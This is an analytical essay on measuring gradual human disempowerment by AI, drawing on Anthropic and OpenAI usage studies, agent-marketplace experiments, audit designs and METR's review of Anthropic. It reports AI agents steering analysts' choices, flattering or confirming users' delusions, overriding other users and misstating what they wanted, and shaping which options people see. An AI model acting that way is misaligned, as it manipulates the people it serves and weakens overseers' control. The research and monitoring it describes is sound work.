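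Companies use people's preferences to train their models, which might also make disempowering replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies by how much people would probably like them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies in general. This is mildly reassuring, because training on such a model would not strongly encourage disempowering replies, but it would not discourage them much either.

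High ratings are not always a bad sign. Someone who asks whether they were wrong to shout at their brother may want a straight answer, and a reply that only asks about their values could be irritating and useless. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

### From one person's judgement to a society's influence

The study takes people's circumstances as given. Under its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values within it. In gradual disempowerment, the circumstances themselves change, leaving people with fewer ways to affect the world.

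Suppose a bank replaces all its loan officers with AI agents, and a rejected applicant asks Claude how to appeal. Claude explains the rules accurately and helps the applicant decide what matters to them, and the applicant writes an honest letter in their own words. Claude would rate this conversation "none" on all three scales. But no employee at the bank will read the letter, so none could take pity on the applicant or refuse to apply an unfair rule. If every bank, tax office and newspaper replaced its staff in this way, the study could still report that conversations with Claude were harmless.

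Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that people designed today's institutions for people, and predicts that some will become "agent-only" where agents are faster or cheaper. Anthropic raised this because groups of agents can collude, sabotage one another or fail to coordinate, not because people would lose influence. A sample of consumer chats would not show the change, because the agents' work happens elsewhere.

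Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment, but they suggest one way the two could be connected. Before people compete with fully autonomous agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, and the people in them let the AI's values replace their own, important work could drift away from what people want while everyone still has a job. Employment statistics would not show this drift, which is a good reason to measure judgement directly. This argument is about work, though, and most of the distortion in the study concerned private life.

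Rating conversations one at a time also hides small effects that all go in the same direction. If 10 million people asked a chatbot about a referendum and its tone changed the votes of 2% of them, all towards the same side, it would shift 200,000 votes. That could decide the result, even though each conversation might look mild or harmless. By contrast, a few thousand severe delusions about unrelated things would do terrible damage to individuals but would hardly change who influences the economy or the state.

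### Professional analysts and their agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) provides the missing evidence about work. Its authors include Alex Tamkin, who proposed the Economic Index and had earlier called for research on human agency. The researchers asked 50 professional analysts to do a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. This kind of analysis involves decisions with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time.

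This result is informative because the agent's preference was assigned at random. In ordinary logs, a person and an agent may agree because one persuaded the other or because they would have made the same choice anyway. If a decision has two options and the agent has no influence, a randomly chosen preference should match the analyst's choice about half the time. An 86% match would then mean that the agent's preference determined the choice in about 72% of cases and matched it by chance in half of the other 28%.

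The analysts did not necessarily make bad decisions. When two options are reasonable, accepting a colleague's suggestion saves time, and most people do it every day. But human colleagues have different preferences, while thousands of firms may use the same model. If that model consistently suggests one way of measuring poverty or credit risk, that method could become standard without anyone having chosen it.

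The experiment also casts doubt on the finding that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code. An analyst who only approves the agent's suggestion may appear in the transcript to have made the decision. The 86% figure comes from only 50 people doing one kind of task, so it could be quite different elsewhere. Companies could, however, repeat the experiment regularly with other professions and newer models.

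### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic has also run experiments in which agents buy and sell, and it can compare the results with what people wanted. In an early one, *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because employees had enough influence over it to talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave each of 69 employees an agent with a $100 budget. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, how much they would pay or accept, and how they wanted to negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

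The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People exchanged the goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had, but participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

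| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | No |

Since the median item cost $12, a difference of $2.50 is substantial. The clearest example is a broken folding bike that the same seller sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale whose midpoint, 4, means fair.

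Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on prices. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey may have been too small to show that some people noticed.

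The bike sale shows how people can lose out without feeling cheated. Suppose the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. Both gain at either price, but of the $50 they gain together, the seller gets $35 with Opus and only $8 with Haiku. This resembles relative disempowerment, except that the lost share went to another person rather than to an economy that people no longer direct.

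People influenced the results by setting prices, but their choice of negotiating style had little or no detectable effect. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, almost all of it because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested more directly how well agents knew what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude about their reading for roughly five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books so that researchers could compare the person's ranking with the agent's.

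Given any two of the ten books, the agent picked the one its owner preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented, so an agent can bargain skilfully for something its owner doesn't much want.

Anthropic then reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. If this holds in real markets, people's results will depend more on which model they can afford, and how an AI company built it, than on how they direct their agents.

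Giving everyone a good agent might not be enough. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) simulated users whose agents had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four such settings. In all of them, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

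Appointing a team leader and stating clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget. Real users might also step in sooner than simulated ones. But if the pattern holds outside the simulations, groups will have a practical reason to let one agent decide for everyone, even though no member would then have an agent arguing only for them.

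## Whether the indicators can warn of disempowerment

A river gauge can warn a town of a flood because the water rises upstream hours before it reaches the houses. People also have to be able to tell a flood from the ordinary rise after a wet weekend, they need a mark on the gauge at which to leave, and the gauge has to stand on the right river. An early-warning indicator for disempowerment has to pass the same four tests:

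- Timing: it changes before people lose influence, while they can still respond.
- Selectivity: it separates harmful changes from harmless ones.
- Action level: it has a value at which someone should do something.
- Coverage: it measures the system at risk, whether that is the economy, culture or the state.

The earlier an indicator appears, the less selective it tends to be. A firm may first try an AI agent years before its staff lose control of anything, but firms whose staff never lose control run such trials too. Early warning matters more for disempowerment than for unemployment, because people who are losing influence are also losing the means to respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises this problem for armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders have given up their authority.

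### Proposed measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measures for each system they worry about. The table compares the main measures with the nearest figures from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Proposed measure | Nearest company figure | What the figure leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's share of GDP | Tasks, tokens and agent running time | The value of the work, and other companies' AI |
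| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Planning and execution decisions in Claude Code, and autonomy scores | How much each decision matters |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | Small experiments such as Project Deal | Real companies' purchases |
| Share of popular content that people create | The kinds of output Claude produces | What the public goes on to read or watch |
| Relationships between people and AI | Sharma and colleagues' ratings of attachment and dependence | A regular series, and other companies' chatbots |
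| Complexity of laws, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | No regular series | Almost everything |

The companies come closest on decisions. They are furthest away on the state, where most of the relevant records belong to governments.

AI's share of GDP is hard to define, and Kulveit and colleagues do not specify how to measure it. Imagine an economy that produces $1 million a year and pays $600,000 of it in wages. AI then takes over half the work for a fee of $50,000, and total output stays the same. Wages fall to $300,000, and the firms' owners keep the $250,000 they save. AI's share of GDP is only 5% if measured by what firms pay for it, but 30% if measured by the wages it replaced. The cheaper AI gets, the more the first method understates how much work AI does.

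Selectivity would be a problem for some of the other proposed measures. Tax codes were long and confusing before anyone used AI to draft them, so an increase in legislative complexity could have little to do with AI. Kulveit and colleagues treat selectivity as an unsolved research problem, and they also ask where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Their list therefore suggests what to monitor, but nobody has yet turned it into a working warning system. *Early Warning Signs for Human Disempowerment*, from the same prototype website that linked the Economic Index to human influence, lists only the disempowerment paper itself as a resource for such warnings.

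### The case for tracking usage

Labour is a sensible place to look for a warning. Kulveit and colleagues note that for over a century about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour, and that consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Wages therefore pay for much of the demand that firms respond to. If the economy stopped needing people's work, wages and employment would probably fall before firms changed what they produce or governments changed how they treat citizens.

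Delegation should come even earlier. Before a firm can decide it needs fewer people, it has to find out whether AI does the work well enough, usually by giving AI some of it. Anthropic calls its five primitives a "leading indicator" of AI's potential economic impacts. It is plausible that delegation comes earlier, but this is unproven.

Usage records are also available sooner than official statistics. The main US employment figures come out monthly, and figures for labour's share of income take longer. Anthropic's new daily sampling lets it follow usage hour by hour (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders benefit less because the company releases its results every few months, but its staff could notice a sudden change within days.

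The logs also contain some evidence about selectivity. Anthropic grouped work conversations by the typical wage of the matching occupation. In the highest-paid group, conversations had 1.53 times as many turns as in the lowest-paid group, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn. Claude therefore did more in the highest-paid work while people stayed more involved, which Anthropic regards as closer to augmentation than displacement. If the number of turns in high-wage work began to fall while Claude's output kept growing, the cause would be worth investigating, though it might only be that Claude was getting more things right the first time.

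Usage data could also serve as a screening tool, even if it can't identify disempowerment by itself. It could show in which occupations people are handing over work to AI fastest, so that researchers know where to run slower and more direct tests. Doctors similarly use a cheap blood test to decide who needs an expensive scan, and they accept that many of the people they scan will turn out to be healthy. Screening is the most defensible use of the data, but it depends on somebody running the follow-up tests.

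### The case against

Relative disempowerment would look like prosperity in most economic statistics. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar outcome as a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms while people lose control of it.

Anthropic's own modelling shows how easily attention shifts from control to income. In the fastest-growing futures in its *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer but society is far wealthier, and the company describes the challenge as sharing the gains broadly. Generous payments would let people keep buying what they want, but people would then depend on whoever set the payments. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state.

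Mathematical measures of power can have the same flaw. One such measure, POWER, scores a situation by how much reward someone could expect from it, averaged over many possible goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) objects that this fails to distinguish control from luck, since a person who receives large rewards regardless of what they do would score highly without influencing anything. Income has the same weakness when used to measure influence.

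Adoption figures are weak on selectivity because they can rise without people being disempowered. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everybody used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many would be delighted. A programmer who gets a better program in half the time has benefited.

The experiment with professional analysts shows that such gains can accompany a loss of influence. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports that the agents' randomly assigned preferences were enough to predict 82% of the analysts' final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Yet the work was better with the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 6% of analyses done with it had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done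 without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The difference in quality rests on few people. *Everything but the Software* (2026) notes that the researchers recruited 61 analysts and 50 used the agent. The comparison group therefore probably had 11 members, and 55% of that group is about six people. The analysts could have produced better work and still let the agent settle most of the open questions. A usage log can't show which matters more.

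The most obvious gap is that the indicators mostly leave out government. Anthropic's *Economics* page describes the team's subject as the impact of AI on "individuals, firms, and economies". A country could automate its courts and police without much effect on the Index. There is also no automation share at which anyone is obliged to act.

### Two firms

A hypothetical wholesaler with 100 employees lets an AI agent buy its stock. Over three years, the share of its $40 million in annual purchases made without human review rises from 5% to 80%, or from $2 million to $32 million. The human buyers move into sales, and nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut.

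An engineering firm uses agents for drawings and calculations and cuts its staff to 60. The remaining staff set the goals of every project and can reverse any of them.

| Indicator | Wholesaler | Engineering firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headcount | Stays at 100 | Falls from 100 to 60 |
| Average pay | No change | Little change |
| Automation share | Rises if the agent's requests are in the sample | Probably rises |
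| Autonomy score | Rises if the agent chooses between suppliers | May rise |
| Purchases without human review | Rises from 5% to 80% | No change |
| Goals that people set and can reverse | Probably falls | Stays at 100% |

Data on jobs and pay alone would raise concern about the engineering firm but not the wholesaler, while data on unreviewed purchases would do the reverse. The usage measures may flag both firms without distinguishing between them.

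The wholesaler's change could still be harmless. Shops used simple software to reorder stock long before AI agents existed, and the agent may be spending most of the $32 million on cardboard boxes from the usual supplier, within a budget that a manager sets. The figure would be more worrying if the agent were choosing new product lines or signing long contracts. A useful measure of unsupervised spending would therefore separate routine orders from long-term commitments.

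The engineering firm's remaining staff are in charge, but forty people have lost their wages and whatever leverage they had. If every firm did the same, people would still run the economy, but far fewer of them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this concentration of power among people from a transfer of power to AI systems, and labour statistics are better at detecting the concentration.

### Planting errors

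One way to check whether the wholesaler's reviewers are really reviewing is to give them something they ought to reject. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests this as a test for "rubber-stamping". Airport security services already do something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans.

Real failures show why the test is needed. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which neither a lawyer nor the trial court noticed that court decisions in the lawyer's filing didn't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later vacated. Such cases come to light by chance, so we can't tell from them how many others went unnoticed.

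*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) gives the quantity of interest:

escape rate = AI errors that nobody audits ÷ all AI errors

The method tries to keep this rate below a chosen limit while people review as few decisions as possible. A firm knows the total number of errors when they are planted, but in ordinary work it learns whether a decision was wrong only by auditing it, so it doesn't know the total.

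Suppose the wholesaler's staff catch 90% of the errors in purchases they review. If a tester plants errors at random across all purchases, staff will catch about 86% of them when 5% of purchases go unreviewed, but only 18% when 80% do. If the tester plants errors only in reviewed purchases, staff will catch 90% in both cases, so the test has to include unreviewed purchases to show the difference.

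A tester would also need to plant roughly 200 errors in each period to reliably detect a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%. That is feasible for a bank but impractical for a bookkeeper with 400 invoices. The tester must then remove any error that gets through before it costs the firm money.

Recent experiments have mostly tested AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted wrong figures in financial briefs and counted how many source lines an AI reviewer looked up, so it measured the reviewer's effort as well as its success. Neither experiment shows how well people would do, but both designs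 could be adapted to test them.

People may well have trouble noticing omissions too, and AI can influence decisions by leaving options out. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, describes "agenda control", in which AI shapes the options people see without making the final choice. If the wholesaler's agent never lists a local supplier, its reviewers have no faulty entry to catch. A tester could instead remove a good option from the list and see whether the reviewers ask for it.

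Many important decisions have no wrong answer that firms could plant. For these, firms could repeat the experiment with their own analysts. The 86% in that experiment would be a poor benchmark because the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, as *Everything but the Software* notes.

A high catch rate doesn't guarantee influence either, since a manager can ignore a clerk who flags every bad purchase. A commenter on the forum post says that institutions can fail even when a reviewer spots the problem, because they respond slowly or fear liability. The commenter also warns that planted errors will mostly resemble failures the tester already expects.

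### Predicting and reversing an AI system's choices

People might also be losing influence if they can no longer predict what a system will do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* compares an artist who can make the picture they have in mind with someone who prompts an AI and picks from the results. The second person may get a beautiful picture, but not the one they wanted.

A test could show the wholesaler's managers a set of possible purchases and ask which ones the agent would make. The set would need equal numbers of purchases the agent would accept and reject. Otherwise, if the agent accepted 90% of offers, a manager who always answered "yes" would score 90% without understanding the agent. Prediction alone is also a weak measure of influence. Prisoners can often predict what their guards will do but have little influence over it. Patients can refuse an operation even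 though they can't predict the surgeon's every movement.

Indicators of how often people reverse AI decisions come closer to measuring disempowerment. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) proposes an index of autonomy from 0 to 1 that includes the share of operational decisions that go ahead without a human override. But a low override rate could mean that the AI makes good decisions, that people are too busy to check them, or that people no longer feel able to disagree.

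A drill would be more informative than an override rate. Every few months, the wholesaler could pick some of the agent's purchases at random, have staff find another supplier, and record the time and cost. It could also switch the agent off for a week to see whether staff can do all its work. Three buyers who can each arrange 20 purchases a day can easily reverse one bad order, but they can't replace an agent that places 300 a day.

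Such a drill can give early warning because people can lose the ability to take work back from AI long before they need it. It also tests for the loss that would make disempowerment permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to restore it, and that dependence on AI need not lead to either loss.

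Still, a firm may be able to do without its AI agent for a week but not for a year, because competitors that kept theirs would undercut it. This economic pressure is central to the disempowerment argument, and no drill inside a single firm can measure it.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a formal study of empowerment, distinguishes outcomes that remain possible from outcomes a person can bring about through their own actions. The wholesaler may still buy from a local supplier, but only if the agent chooses one. A measure of possible outcomes would show no change, even though the staff had less influence.

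### Asking people

Interviews can reveal why people stop checking an agent's work, which logs rarely show. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they supervised their agents less as they became more confident in them. One said that following an agent too closely turned them from a user benefiting from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Supervision also depended on risk, task difficulty and time pressure, so the same person might watch one job closely and ignore another.

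AI can interview people on a large scale. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude users in 159 countries talked to an AI interviewer in 70 languages. One Israeli lawyer said that using AI to review contracts saved time, but worried about losing the ability to read without it, a fear the automation share could not have revealed.

But people can't report a loss of influence they haven't noticed. Herdagdelen and colleagues report that more than half of the analysts in the experiment rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Heavy delegators' optimism about their careers is also weak evidence that they have kept their influence.

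The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, which suggests that interviewers should start with what people did and then ask how much control they felt. Recording people's views before the AI gives its own would be better still. *Everything but the Software* proposes that people write down the alternatives and their reasons before they accept an agent's recommendation, but it did not test this. If an accountant changed their written view after seeing the agent's answer, a researcher could ask whether the agent had given a good argument or merely a confident one.

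### Action levels and dashboards

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) come closest to defining an action level. They note that there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making, and propose studying "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. Their metrics cover how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them.

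If AI systems hold two seats on a five-member committee that decides by majority, they still need at least one person's vote to pass a decision. Once they hold three, they can decide without any people, even though their share of seats has risen only from 40% to 60% and the smallest winning coalition still has three members. A rule that AI may never hold a third seat would therefore have a clear justification.

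A committee of five people would get a perfect score for human membership even if an AI had chosen every option they considered. Moon and Boudreaux recognise this and recommend testing separately whether AI shapes the options that reach decision-makers. They also want minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government and critical infrastructure. Boudreaux says RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making, though the effect will depend heavily on how organisations use the model.

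*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against treating AI indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. That caution is reasonable when the indicators are this ambiguous, but without a threshold agreed in advance, each further step will look too small to justify stopping. A sensible compromise is to investigate when an indicator reaches the agreed threshold. For example, the wholesaler could require an outside test of its reviewers once half its purchases go through unreviewed.

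Public dashboards could make such figures easier to follow. *Tracking AI Influence* is an independent website intended to gather indicators of AI's influence across the economy, culture and society, a broader scope than that of Anthropic's dashboard. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a composite index of power and contrasts it with the Economic Index, which it classes as a measure of the AI economy. The proposed index would compare groups such as technology companies, policymakers and civil society. It could show power concentrating in a few companies, but it would not directly show people losing power to AI systems. The paper sets out the concept and leaves the choice of indicators to later consultation with experts.

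Combining indicators into one number can also hide a sharp decline in one of them. If an index averages four scores, a 75-point deterioration in unsupervised spending leaves the average unchanged when income, employment and satisfaction each improve by 25 points. A dashboard for disempowerment should therefore show its indicators separately. It would also need data from the organisations that use AI, since how much the wholesaler's agent spends without review appears in the wholesaler's accounts, not in Claude's chat logs.

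## Who controls the data and decides what is published

The chat logs belong to the AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which conversations to sample, what to ask about them and which results to release. An outsider who suspects a mistake can check only against what the companies have made public.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has released data alongside the Economic Index from the start. Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025), a page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the files for the March 2025 edition. They include each O*NET task's share of use, its mix of automation and augmentation, and code for reproducing the report's results, but no transcripts.

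Later releases are larger. *AI Economic Pulse*, a dashboard that an outsider built from the February 2026 data, lists 96 megabytes of chat data, 44 megabytes of API data and exposure scores for more than 800 occupations. According to the dashboard, a country needs at least 200 conversations to be included and a region within a country needs at least 100, so places with few users are left out.

Outsiders can use these files to redo Anthropic's calculations. The documentation for the September 2025 release, copied in Baselight's *Anthropic Economic Index*, describes one file of raw counts and percentages and another of measures calculated from them, such as the automation share. Anyone who thinks the total should include conversations without a pattern can add them back and recalculate the share.

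The counts are harder to check. Suppose Claude labels 400 of 1,000 conversations as directive, and a researcher suspects that 80 of those were collaborations. The published files would look the same whether or not the researcher is right. Anthropic has published instructions for its main classifiers, so the researcher could have Claude apply them to other conversations, but that would not show how many labels were wrong in Anthropic's sample.

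OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* has the same limitation. Its appendix gives the classifiers' instructions, and the researchers tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Outsiders can repeat that test, but they can't reclassify the 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations behind the results. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, is easier to examine because it contains no user conversations. OpenAI published 220 of the test's 1,320 tasks.

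| What an outsider might want to check | Possible with public material? |
| --- | --- |
| The automation share, given the counts | Yes, where Anthropic released the counts |
| How the classifiers perform on other conversations | Yes, with a model that is still available |
| Whether the sampled conversations have the right labels | No |
| How many sessions each product handles | Only from occasional company statements |
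| Whether the company has results it did not publish | No |

Privacy is a good reason to withhold transcripts, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and failing marriages. But the number of sessions each product handles would identify nobody, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold it, and keeping it secret protects the companies from competitors.

Outsiders also get less detail about timing than Anthropic's own staff. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations every day but released the data as monthly totals. If tax questions ran at eight times their usual level for two days in April and at the usual level for the other 28, the monthly figure would be only about 1.5 times the usual one. Anthropic did publish a chart of the spike in tax questions, but outsiders can't search the monthly data for spikes that Anthropic didn't chart.

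Some checks will become impossible with time. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so an outside team invited in next year probably couldn't relabel the first sample, from December 2024. It also retires old models, including some it used as classifiers. If nobody outside the company checks the labels while the conversations and models still exist, readers may have to take the early part of the record on trust.

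The releases are still valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's classification of tasks for part of their payroll study, and once the data were public, Anthropic had no control over what they found.

### Use that the companies cannot see

Neither company's data cover its rivals' products, and Anthropic's data don't cover all use of Claude. Its API figures include only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so they exclude, for example, a bank's use of Claude through another company's cloud service.

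Openly downloadable models leave a larger gap, because an organisation can run them on its own computers without sending any records to the developer. If a hospital group that gives Claude 10,000 tasks a month moves 9,000 of them to a downloaded model, its use falls by 90% in Anthropic's records, although the hospitals delegate as much as before.

Pooling the records of every large AI company would not solve this problem. Courts, police forces and armies handle sensitive information, so they are among the organisations with the most reason to run models privately. Kulveit and colleagues worry especially about what happens when such institutions stop needing people, so the records missing from the pool could be among the most important for detecting disempowerment.

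### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

A study that a company decides not to publish is even harder to detect than missing data. In December 2025, *Wired* reported accusations that OpenAI was holding back research on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had co-written *How People Use ChatGPT*, left the company in September, the month that paper appeared. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that in a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI.

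*Wired* relied on anonymous sources for much of its account. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, four of them said at least two members of the economic research team had quit, frustrated by what they saw as censorship.

Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo soon after Cunningham's departure that besides publishing research on "hard subjects", OpenAI should "build solutions". He denied that he wanted OpenAI to avoid those subjects. According to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), the company replied publicly that it had only expanded the team's scope.

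Cunningham's message is the strongest evidence for the accusation because he is named and saw the work from the inside. However, the public knows of the message only through people who described it to a journalist. The anonymous sources may be right, and employees have reason not to criticise their employer under their own names, but outsiders can't tell how much each source saw.

Kwon's memo is consistent with both sides' accounts. A company might tell its economists to work on solutions because it wanted to hide bad news, or because it felt responsible for problems it was helping to cause. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle this either, since a team can take on more subjects while publishing less about harm. The company has published detailed research since then, including the Codex study, but that study is mainly about how people are adopting one of OpenAI's own products.

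Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published study is accurate. Suppose a team completes ten sound studies, five reassuring and five worrying, and the company publishes all the reassuring ones but only one of the worrying ones. About 83% of the published studies would then be reassuring, compared with 50% of those completed.

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with drug trials, and many now have to register a trial before it starts. AI companies could likewise announce each economic study when they begin it and later explain any they drop. This would help test accusations like Cunningham's without depending on leaks, but not if managers discouraged researchers from proposing awkward studies.

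### Reasons to play down harm and reasons to exaggerate

An AI company has reasons to play down harm, because news of lost jobs invites regulation and makes customers' employees hostile. It also has reasons to exaggerate what its product can do, because investors and employers will pay more if they think it is more capable. Critics and salespeople can sometimes use the same result. Two thirds of the firms in Anthropic's interviews say they are hiring less because of AI, which is bad news for graduates but could help sell the product to a finance director.

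Counting the unwelcome findings a company publishes is therefore a poor test of its honesty, because it matters whether a finding hurts the company's political position, its sales or both.

Anthropic's reports of reduced hiring are politically awkward but commercially useful. The same is true of its economic scenarios, in which knowledge workers do badly only when AI is extraordinarily productive. The hiring reports also offer less independent confirmation than they seem to, because Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory worked on both the interviews and the study of Anthropic's own workforce.

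Other findings are evidence against exaggeration, including McCrory's on unemployment, the losses of the shop Claude ran, and OpenAI's report that few individual users had tried Codex.

The study by Sharma and colleagues is the best evidence against systematic suppression at Anthropic, because its finding that Claude had confirmed users' delusions is unlikely to help sell Claude. The experiment in which agents steered professional analysts is weaker evidence, because the analysts also did better work.

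An honest caveat may not undo the effect of an impressive number, because people are more likely to remember the number. The Decoder reports that, by Anthropic's count, its developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before it introduced coding agents. To its credit, Anthropic added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate of the boost from one of its models was fourfold, and the company thought even that was somewhat high.

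In one case, Anthropic also gave the public a more cautious account than it gave an outside reviewer. In August 2026 it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. The public wording was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

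### Academic co-authors and outside grants

A company can make its research more credible by bringing in academics whose reputations don't depend on the company. David Deming, a Harvard economist, co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, and OpenAI has worked with Jason Furman and Michael Strain on how to measure AI's effects on jobs. An outside co-author can object to a misleading claim and refuse to sign the paper.

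The company still chooses its academic co-authors and controls the data, so academics who hope to use the data again have a reason to avoid conflict with the company. A contract that let them publish without the company's approval, after a short check for private information, would protect their independence more than a university affiliation alone. Academics may also join the company, as Anton Korinek did.

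Anthropic's Economic Futures programme offers grants that let outsiders run the research themselves. But unless a grant also brings access to internal records, its recipients have to rely on public files. They may also want another grant, which could influence what they publish. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using employment records from a payroll company.

### METR's access to Anthropic

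In the most ambitious recent outside check, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. The study did not concern Anthropic's economic data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, from August to October, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use.

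METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Its benchmark analysis found a rate 1.9 times the earlier one for Anthropic's models, and 1.4 times when it included those of other developers.

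METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

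That table makes the arrangement much better than an ordinary company report, in which readers don't know what is missing. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because the evidence is redacted, other groups can't check whether they would interpret it differently.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but that a company can still show it to a committee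 in confidence. That seems right, although each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely.

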